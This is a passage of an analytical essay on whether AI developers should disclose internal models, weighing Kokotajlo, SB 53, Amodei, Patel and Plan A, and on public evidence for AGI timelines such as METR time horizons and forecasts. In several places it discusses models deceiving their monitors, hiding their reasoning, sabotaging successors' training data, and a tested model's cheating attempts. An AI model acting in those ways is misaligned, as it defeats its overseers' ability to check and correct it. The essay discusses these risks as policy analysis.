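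That is a good reply to the fear that news of AGI would make rivals try harder, but a laboratory already working at full effort could still go faster if it learned which approach works. Events since 2025 also suggest that companies are not always racing as hard as they can. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for over a week in autumn 2026, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next one. Either might stop holding back if a competitor announced AGI.

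### What he would disclose, and the objections

Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish what their best internal systems could do, along with their *safety cases*, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. He also wanted employees to be free to describe how their companies were using these systems. He did not want companies to publish everything, though. For instance, he would keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

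He also proposed that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers, such as academics, access to every model still in internal use. The researchers would look for ways to make the models misbehave and study how to align them. They would use the models on the companies' servers under heavy monitoring, so no researcher would get a copy of the weights.

One commenter objected that these measures would still speed up rivals a great deal. Other companies could learn from internal test results which line of research to pursue, and evidence of success would help them raise very large sums. Outsiders with access could also use *distillation*, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The commenter mainly had in mind other American companies and developers who release their models openly. They might not learn the same things by spying, so Kokotajlo's point about the Chinese government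 does not answer the objection.

Another reader replied that this explains why no company would disclose so much on its own, but not why a government shouldn't require every company to do so. The case for such a rule then depends on whether the leading company would spend more on safety if its competitors were further behind. If it would not, helping competitors catch up does little harm to safety, and involving more people might do some good.

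The first commenter was only partly persuaded by this reply. A company that guards its secrets well may also be more careful in other respects, so a transparency rule could do the most damage to the developer one would most like to see ahead. The commenter also thought public pressure might, on balance, reduce spending on safety, because of questions about publicity, the law and the economy, but put the chance of this at only 2% to 20%.

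Misuse is a separate problem, because it is hard to tell from a conversation whether a person asking about a pathogen is testing the model or planning an attack. Some safety researchers need a *helpful-only* model, a version that follows even dangerous instructions, because refusals make it harder to find out what a model can do. The commenter pointed out that companies did not share helpful-only versions of even their existing models with academics.

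Supporters of access answered that 10,000 known researchers are much easier to watch than the general public. The commenter eventually agreed that good monitoring was possible, especially if each researcher had limited use of the model and people read about 0.1% of the conversations. If each researcher held 50 conversations a week, staff would have to read a manageable 500 a week. An attacker would probably escape such a small random check, however, so the company would also need automatic systems to choose suspicious conversations for review.

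Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, doubted that publicity would spread power. This doubt has some merit, because people don't gain control over an AGI project by learning about it. A government might respond to the news by seizing the project, which would leave a different small group in charge. Publicity allows legislators and courts to intervene, but a short timeline gives them little time to do so. Kokotajlo's case is therefore stronger on safety, where an outsider can contribute just by finding a flaw, than on the concentration of power.

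### What developers must already disclose

Before he wrote the essay, Kokotajlo had looked for disclosure rules that people with different forecasts could support. He and Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed four in *Time* magazine in October 2024. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and Ball had opposed it.

They wanted companies to tell the public when they first observed an important new capability in a model, even one still in development. They also wanted companies to publish their safety cases and the goals and rules they trained their models to follow, and they wanted the law to protect employees who reported dangerous practices. A company could do all this without explaining how it had produced the new capability. Someone who doubts that AGI is near could support these measures too, since a company with nothing alarming to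 report would lose little by saying so.

California adopted some of these ideas in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The largest developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of a model, such as the model getting around the people and systems that oversee it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report certain safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

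But the public learns much less than Kokotajlo and Ball wanted. The summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's open-records law, and a developer may cut trade secrets from what it publishes. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it releases the model, not when its staff start using it. A company could therefore build AGI, use it for months and comply with SB 53 without telling the public what the AGI could do.

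New York's legislators amended the state's RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it depends heavily on plans that the developers write themselves.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, described a weakness of disclosure laws such as SB 53. Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the law and kept its real safety policy in another. thezvi thought any company could write a report that met the legal requirements and revealed little, but found that the reports Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to publish often contained alarming or embarrassing information. A disclosure law is therefore likely to get the most information from companies that were already willing to disclose and least need the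 law.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed stricter rules for the whole industry. He thought AI was surpassing people in one field after another and that developers had to slow down enough to handle it safely. He rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

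Two of Amodei's proposals concern what happens inside a company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that developers would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they began training it or using it internally, not only when they released it. Regulators could then block internal use as well as release. SB 53 requires developers to have a plan for internal risks, but it doesn't give the state that power.

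The other proposal is a waiting period. Amodei distinguished AI that helps people with research from full recursive self-improvement, which has no human involvement. To prevent the second, the proposal would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait, and the company could use the model for safety work in the meantime.

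Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The period could grow, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

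The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment was absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He supposed, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach its most dangerous stage. On that assumption, waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days under the law Amodei proposed would add up to between 360 and 540 days.

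Either way, the benefit depends on how the company uses the ninety days. Testing whether a model deceives its monitors is more useful than having staff prepare the next training run by hand and wait for permission to begin. The rule forbids only the use of the new model, so a company could keep working on capabilities with the previous one.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its next model or would see the new date arrive. The company also decides which research counts as safety work. The blog found one reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had mentioned a postponement of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, and a company can face legal action for false statements there. That is better evidence than an essay by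 Anthropic's chief executive, but it does not help anyone check the 14-day rule.

The waiting period also doesn't require any disclosure by itself. A company could train a model, tell the public nothing about it, wait 90 days and then use it to build the next one. Amodei proposed outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies as separate measures, so regulators and evaluators would learn a good deal under his plan as a whole. Kokotajlo wanted the public and thousands of independent researchers to know as well.

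### Patel's amendment

Two days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed adding a public release to the waiting period. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argued that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He wanted the rule to apply to the whole industry.

He did not want companies to release models as soon as they had trained them. They could first make a model honest and build safeguards against its use for biological weapons or cyberattacks. They could also make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own AI while American companies were waiting. In his example, Anthropic could not use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable, the public version, was also available.

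Patel wrote this partly in answer to people who think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release, a view held by some of the employees who spoke to Axios. He replied that a model too dangerous for the public is certainly too dangerous to use for building the next generation of AI. He compared a company that kept such a model for its own research to someone who decides a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

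He expected companies to keep more and more to themselves unless something stopped them. The *internal-external gap* is the difference, in months or in capability, between a company's best internal model and its best public one. If the gap stayed at three months but AI helped researchers do a year's work in that time, the public model would be behind by what used to be a year of progress.

Patel thought the gap in months would grow too. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and a product, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks that are of no use in AI research, such as designing slides. This slows work on the next model. Releases may also become unpopular as each new model threatens more jobs, while internal research attracts less attention.

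AI companies may come to need their customers less. Patel cited a leaked letter from Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The fund also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel concluded that these companies were mainly in the business of self-improvement and served customers along the way.

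An investor's estimates in a leaked letter are not very reliable evidence. Anthropic also had good reasons to keep selling its models, since it had just become a public company and its research is expensive. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Patel's forecast could still be right about a later stage, when a company might expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by serving customers.

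His rule would also help with a problem that none of the disclosure laws solves. When a company announces that it has a model close to AGI, outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. If they can use the model themselves, they have direct evidence about premise 1 and don't need to guess at the company's motives. Partly for this reason, Patel expected public release to alert voters and governments. A version with some abilities switched off would provide weaker evidence than the full model, but better evidence than a press release.

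### Whether a model safe for the public is safe to build its successor

Patel's argument depends on his claim that the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If so, a company that cannot yet release a model safely should not use it for self-improvement.

The claim is plausible for monitoring. Patel argued that if a company's monitoring system cannot detect a model helping a user make a weapon, it could not be relied on to catch a group of AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. Similarly, a model that hides its reasoning from the people who check it is dangerous in public use and more dangerous inside a company, where it has access to the code and data used to build its successor.

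But public release carries a risk of misuse that internal use mostly doesn't. If a model honestly does whatever its user asks, a terrorist could ask it for help with a pathogen, so the company cannot release it without strong safeguards. The company's own researchers, though, have no wish to build a weapon, and the model would not sabotage their work. The company has then solved the problem that matters most for building a successor, even though it has not made the model safe to release.

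Patel might answer that a more capable successor will be able to help terrorists more effectively. That is true, and it is a reason to secure and test the successor, but it doesn't show that the present model is unsafe in the hands of the people training the next one. An obedient model would also be dangerous if the company's leaders misused it, which was Kokotajlo's worry about concentrated power, but safeguards against outside users would do little to stop them.

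The claim also does not show that a model released without trouble is safe to use internally. Even if every public problem were also an internal one, a model could pass the public test and fail the internal one. AdamYedidia (2026) made this point in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, a mostly favourable reply on LessWrong. AdamYedidia had become much more willing to see very powerful models released, but doubted that a trouble-free public period would be much evidence that a model was safe for self-improvement.

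One of Patel's own exceptions makes this doubt more serious. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, 90 days of public use will not show how the model behaves when it does such research. Users may find strange habits, dishonest answers and ways around its safeguards, but they will not learn whether it plants flaws in training code, because it will have refused to write any. To test that, companies would have to let at least some outside researchers use the unrestricted version under supervision, as Kokotajlo proposed.

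Patel's rule therefore best suits the fear that a model will deceive or escape its makers. If the only danger is that strangers would misuse an otherwise trustworthy model, the company has a reasonable case for using it privately first. Patel's rule would forbid this, and if nobody found adequate safeguards against misuse, the company could never use that model to build another. That would not have bothered AdamYedidia, who preferred that companies stop making more capable models altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also wanted to go further than Patel or Amodei, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that they had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

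### Publishing the training methods as well

Kokotajlo's essay would have let companies keep their training methods secret. A year later, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project went much further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario they offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, developers are on course to create superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

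*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles for a deal between governments. The governments would ban rapid self-improvement by automated AI research, require "total research transparency", let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, and make progress reversible in case the deal broke down. Each side could destroy computing hardware that the other had built since the deal, for instance with a remote switch.

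Research transparency would make public the work of data centres that train the most advanced models, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Proponents of the plan expected it to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and hidden biases, and make cheating on the agreement harder. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* described the appeal as a chance to find out which practices are frightening and stop them.

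Aschenbrenner wanted to protect these same training methods like military secrets. He and Kokotajlo both expected AGI within a few years and feared a race with China, but they reached opposite conclusions about keeping the methods secret. Aschenbrenner assumed the race would continue, so any method China learned would shrink America's lead. In *Plan A*, both countries have agreed to limit how fast they advance and can check that the other is complying, so a lead and the secrets that protect it are worth much less.

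Under the deal, there is also less reason to worry that openness would leave more developers close together at the front, as Bostrom warned. If a treaty slows everyone down, a careful developer can stop to make its AI safe without falling behind. *Plan A* aims to keep developers close together, to prevent any one project from gaining overwhelming power.

The argument for publishing methods therefore depends on the deal. If one company published its methods without an agreement, its competitors would use them, and the race would become closer but no slower. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project puts the international agreement first, but its later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start without China, through regulation inside the United States. A domestic law could require American companies to share their methods with one another or with a regulator, but anything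 they published openly would also reach Chinese developers, who would not be bound by the law.

Another difficulty is that the plan cannot undo the spread of knowledge. If the deal collapsed after five years of openness, each side could destroy the other's new computing hardware, but both would still know every method published in those years. That knowledge would let them build more capable AI on the remaining hardware than they could have built before the deal.

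## How near AGI is on the public evidence

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Patel disagree about what AI companies should keep secret, but all of them expect AGI soon. Without access to unreleased models or unpublished experiments, people outside the companies can test that premise by extending a measured trend in what models do, collecting the judgments of many forecasters, or modeling how much faster AI research goes once AI does part of it. The resulting dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are for different events.

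### Extending a measured trend

Most public arguments for short timelines now rely on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model with a two-hour time horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, so it doesn't work alone for two hours.

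METR uses about 230 self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays experienced professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful attempt, it estimates the time. A model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March post, METR (2026) explained the curve it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

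P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.6. For a 40-hour task, the formula gives 1/(1 + (40/12)^0.6), or about a one in three chance of success. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours at the time, so that figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

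Time horizons have grown very fast. In the figures that METR (2026) published in January, GPT-4 (2023) had a time horizon of under four minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) one hour, and GPT-5 (August 2025) about three and a half hours. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

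In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned there that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated" in a progress report covering February. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

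Small choices in method can change the estimate substantially near this ceiling. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR recalculated the result as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the assumed performance was better. This happened because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it to the right.

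In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more attempts to cheat than with any public model it had tested in the same way. According to R&D World, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

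The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their latest values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

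### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the starting value of 16 hours. Growth of that size takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4), which is about 13.5 months if the time horizon doubles every four months and about 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model would reach a time horizon of a working month around May 2027 on the faster trend and in spring 2028 on the slower one. If the starting value is off by a factor of 2.3, the first date would move by about five months and the second by about eight.

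Reliability makes a bigger difference. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon is 70 minutes, about seven doublings short of a working month. If this horizon grows at the same rate from February 2026, a model would reach a month in mid-2028 or spring 2030. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore adds a long delay, and even 80% is far too low for some work.

None of these is a date for AGI. One of the original paper's authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that people drew conclusions the evidence did not support. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AGI as defined here would not have to make coffee, but it would have to do nearly all cognitive work, of which METR's tasks cover a small part.

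METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a month-long project hard. They don't require knowing a project's history or consulting colleagues or a customer, and a program can check the answers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An experienced employee who knows the company's software would do the same work faster. METR also found that models' success dropped substantially when people judged the quality of the work as a whole.

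A further reason for caution is that some of the early growth in time horizons was easier than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty was close to the one METR assumes, so his result does not predict a slowdown.

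On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added that these capabilities were also becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

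Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training has worked very well for code and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. The time horizon might therefore reach a month on schedule while models stayed mediocre at much of what researchers and managers do.

Trends can also lead people to underestimate progress. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Another group measures models' time horizons when they don't write out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it expected these to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.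 *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra, which OpenAI released that September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Anyone who had used the earlier trend to argue that AGI was far off would have been wrong about this ability within months.

### Asking forecasters

Survey respondents can consider factors that no single trend covers, such as regulation, money and the difficulty of physical work. The organisers write a question precise enough to settle later, ask people for probabilities or dates, and usually report the median. But the answers depend on the question's wording, and forecasters who have all read the same few studies may make the same mistakes.

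In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. By late July, about 1,800 people had answered one question about general AI on Metaculus, a website where anybody can forecast, and about 1,900 had answered another. The AI Futures Project, a small team with its own forecasting model, gave the forecast below in 2025 while defending the timeline in *AI 2027*.

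| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same, with the same condition | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a list of demanding tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
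| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a list of easier tests, including a short Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI does the coding in AI research about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people | 2029 and 2030, in two versions of the model |

The estimate in the first row assumes that most members of the institute's panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and the panel put the chance of that at 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so its unconditional median is later than 2050.

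Even so, the dates conflict less than they seem to, because they are for different events. Someone could consistently expect AI to pass Metaculus's easier tests in 2028, write nearly all the code in AI research by 2030, and still be worse than a very good lawyer, teacher or architect in 2045. The institute's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every such occupation, so its date depends on the one that is hardest to automate. The AI Futures Project's event, the automation of coding in AI research, may matter most to the argument for secrecy, since Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both fear a system that speeds up AI research, whether or not it can do other jobs.

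Experts have recently tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from benchmark results that its median expert was probably doing so by a substantial margin. That is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel's median forecast, but it doesn't show how much sooner, because AI can exceed expectations on benchmarks without exceeding them in every occupation.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

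Trends and surveys both leave open what happens when AI starts doing the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project tried to account for this in *AI 2027*, a story it published in April 2025. It also published a simulation of how soon developers would build a *superhuman coder*, the event in the last row of the table.

One version extended METR's trend, starting in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. One forecaster assumed that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half of work, and the other, Eli Lifland, assumed ten years. They gave about equal weight to a constant doubling time and to one that shrank by 10% with each doubling. The model then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI's help with research.

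A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and found that the second kind of growth makes the time horizon infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months in total. In titotal's example, an AI that could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

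The time horizon a superhuman coder is assumed to need also makes little difference to the forecast date if each doubling takes less time than the last. The two forecasters' thresholds, a month and a half and ten years, differ eightyfold. Reaching them from 15 minutes takes about 10 and 16 doublings. If every doubling takes the same time, the thresholds are about 45 and 73 months away. If doublings get faster, they are 29 and 37 months away, a gap of only eight months, before any allowance for AI's help with research.

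titotal did not claim that growth cannot speed up. The complaint was that the team had little evidence for this particular curve, and had treated the 10% as certain although the result depended on it heavily. titotal also found that a widely shared graph did not match a typical run of the model, and that one of the arguments for faster growth actually pointed the other way. The team had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if that is so, earlier models were finished longer before their release dates, and real progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

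Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, offered a $500 reward for the mistakes, dropped the argument about release dates and promised to correct the graph. He admitted the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". But he still thought growth might well speed up, because an AI that can do a 100-year project probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten may take many. He also thought a model shouldn't leave out something important merely because nobody had measured it. His updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He said the chance would still be above 10% without any built-in acceleration.

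Lifland's defence of the conclusion is reasonable, but if the forecasters chose the important numbers by intuition, the simulation is mainly evidence of what their intuitions imply. One reader of the exchange made this point, adding that the intuitions of people with a good forecasting record are still some evidence. METR's January note found the same sensitivity in a later model from the project, where changing one number, which sets how much harder each doubling is than the last, could move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

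The exchange also shows why it is useful to publish one's reasons. titotal had no connection with an AI company and worked in spare time, but could find the errors because the team had released the code. If the AI Futures Project had announced only "superhuman coders, perhaps by 2027", nobody outside it would have known that the date depended on an unsupported 10%.

### How the predictions have done

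*AI 2027* made enough predictions for readers to check its accuracy. In August 2025 a forum user, tdko, compared the newly released GPT-5 with the scenario's curve for accelerating growth, which put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but the best model scored about 75%. tdko doubted that any model would catch up with the curve by December, and none did. The highest value in Metavert's table for a model released in 2025 is 66 minutes, for GPT-5.2.

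In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam reached a similar verdict from different evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI. Naam found that models could handle only much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. On OpenAI's figures, the length of task they could complete with 80% reliability had also grown far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. He thought the gap between forecasts and reality was widening.

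But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that month that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He was judging by how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, which METR had just studied. The two verdicts can both be right, because AI may be worse at long projects than the scenario predicted and still save researchers more time, for instance by doing thousands of short jobs quickly. If so, the time horizon is a poorer guide to the automation of research than the team assumed when it built a model on it.

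### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI has begun to help with AI research, but it is less clear whether this will make progress keep accelerating or speed it up only once. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for continued acceleration. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that gets faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

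Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort on them has also roughly tripled, so the first quantity, the return to research, is set at 1. The third quantity, estimated from past models, is 6.5, which means that making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points to a model's score. The product of the three exceeds 1 if the middle quantity is above 1/6.5, meaning that each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

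Suppose researchers triple the efficiency of their algorithms, and the next model scores seven points higher. Tripling efficiency again at the same pace takes about three times the research effort. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, seven points compound to roughly that amount, and progress continues at the same pace without more people or hardware. If each point adds less, progress slows unless the company hires more people or buys more hardware.

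Nobody has measured the middle quantity directly. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated it from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when such tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort less than twofold, but it needs to triple. They also thought the engineers had very probably overestimated the benefit, which would put the true figure further below the threshold.

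However, the 9% estimate is an average over more than a year, and the authors expected the benefit of each point to be rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent figure could therefore be above 15%.

They listed several obstacles that could still stop an acceleration. New algorithms may only show their worth in larger training runs, and testing ideas takes computing power that more capable models cannot replace. Much past progress may have come from better data. AI may also quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find automatically. It might get better at tuning training code, and score higher on benchmarks that measure this, without getting better at producing the original ideas that would lead to broader abilities. In a July summary for METR (2026), two of the authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any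 of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The METR study that thezvi discussed came out on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported the study's main estimate, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was much less certain of this. METR had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

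A doubling is strong evidence against the view that AI contributes little to AI research. It is weaker evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because the definition requires progress to accelerate without added computing power, and Anthropic was adding it throughout. METR acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster than it was. METR also measured the kind of task that models do best. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* noted that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on what caused the doubling.

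Public evidence suggests that AI able to complete month-long, well-specified software projects about half the time could plausibly arrive in 2027 or 2028. AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, is much harder to date. It could follow within a few years if the gains in research carry over to work that needs judgment, but the public evidence doesn't show that they will. Premise 1 of the case for secrecy is therefore credible as a claim that AGI *may* be near, but the evidence doesn't show that it almost certainly is.

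### What has become of the 2019 claims

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words arguing that the chance of this by 2036 was more than 10%. People with long timelines replied that there was no evidence of such AI arriving in the next 30 years or so. Today, someone who gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2036 would be considered a sceptic.

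The organisation in Taylor's 2019 essay forecast AGI within 20 years, by 2039, and the technology managers forecast it within ten, by 2029. Neither date has arrived, so neither forecast has failed or succeeded. The next forecast date is Aschenbrenner's, 2027.

The 20-year claim looks considerably better now than when Taylor attacked it. In 2019 the best-known language model was GPT-2, and METR put its time horizon between half a second and three seconds in its January note. Seven years later the best measured model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That increase would have surprised someone who expected AGI by 2039 much less than someone who thought it was a century away. It doesn't show that the organisation's secret reasons were good, because even if AGI arrives in 2035, it may come from methods that nobody there had in mind.

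The larger change is that doubters can now check more of the evidence themselves. In 2019 METR's trend did not exist, and people had to weigh one researcher's impression of deep learning against another's. METR now publishes its results and analysis code, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could look for mistakes without an AI company's help. METR keeps about 85% of its test tasks private, but anyone can try the released models on their own tasks.

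AI companies still keep private most of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up their research, such as the scores of unreleased models and the reasons for thinking that AI caused the speed-up. A company that says AGI may be near because models are improving quickly can now give its reasons in full without revealing how to build anything. It needs secret evidence only for the stronger claim that its own research has begun to speed itself up.

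## Whether insiders know more, and how outsiders can check

Employees of AI companies use unreleased models and know how the latest training runs went. When one of them says AGI is near, an outsider has to decide how much this private evidence should change a forecast based on public trends.

How much insiders' knowledge helps them predict AGI depends partly on how far ahead they can see. If a company's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, its staff know roughly what everyone else will know in six months. That helps a lot in judging whether AGI will arrive next year, but much less in choosing between 2032 and 2047, because the next model doesn't show whether progress will continue for another decade. Private evidence therefore matters most if AGI is near, which is also when defenders of secrecy most want to withhold it.

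### How far ahead the internal models are

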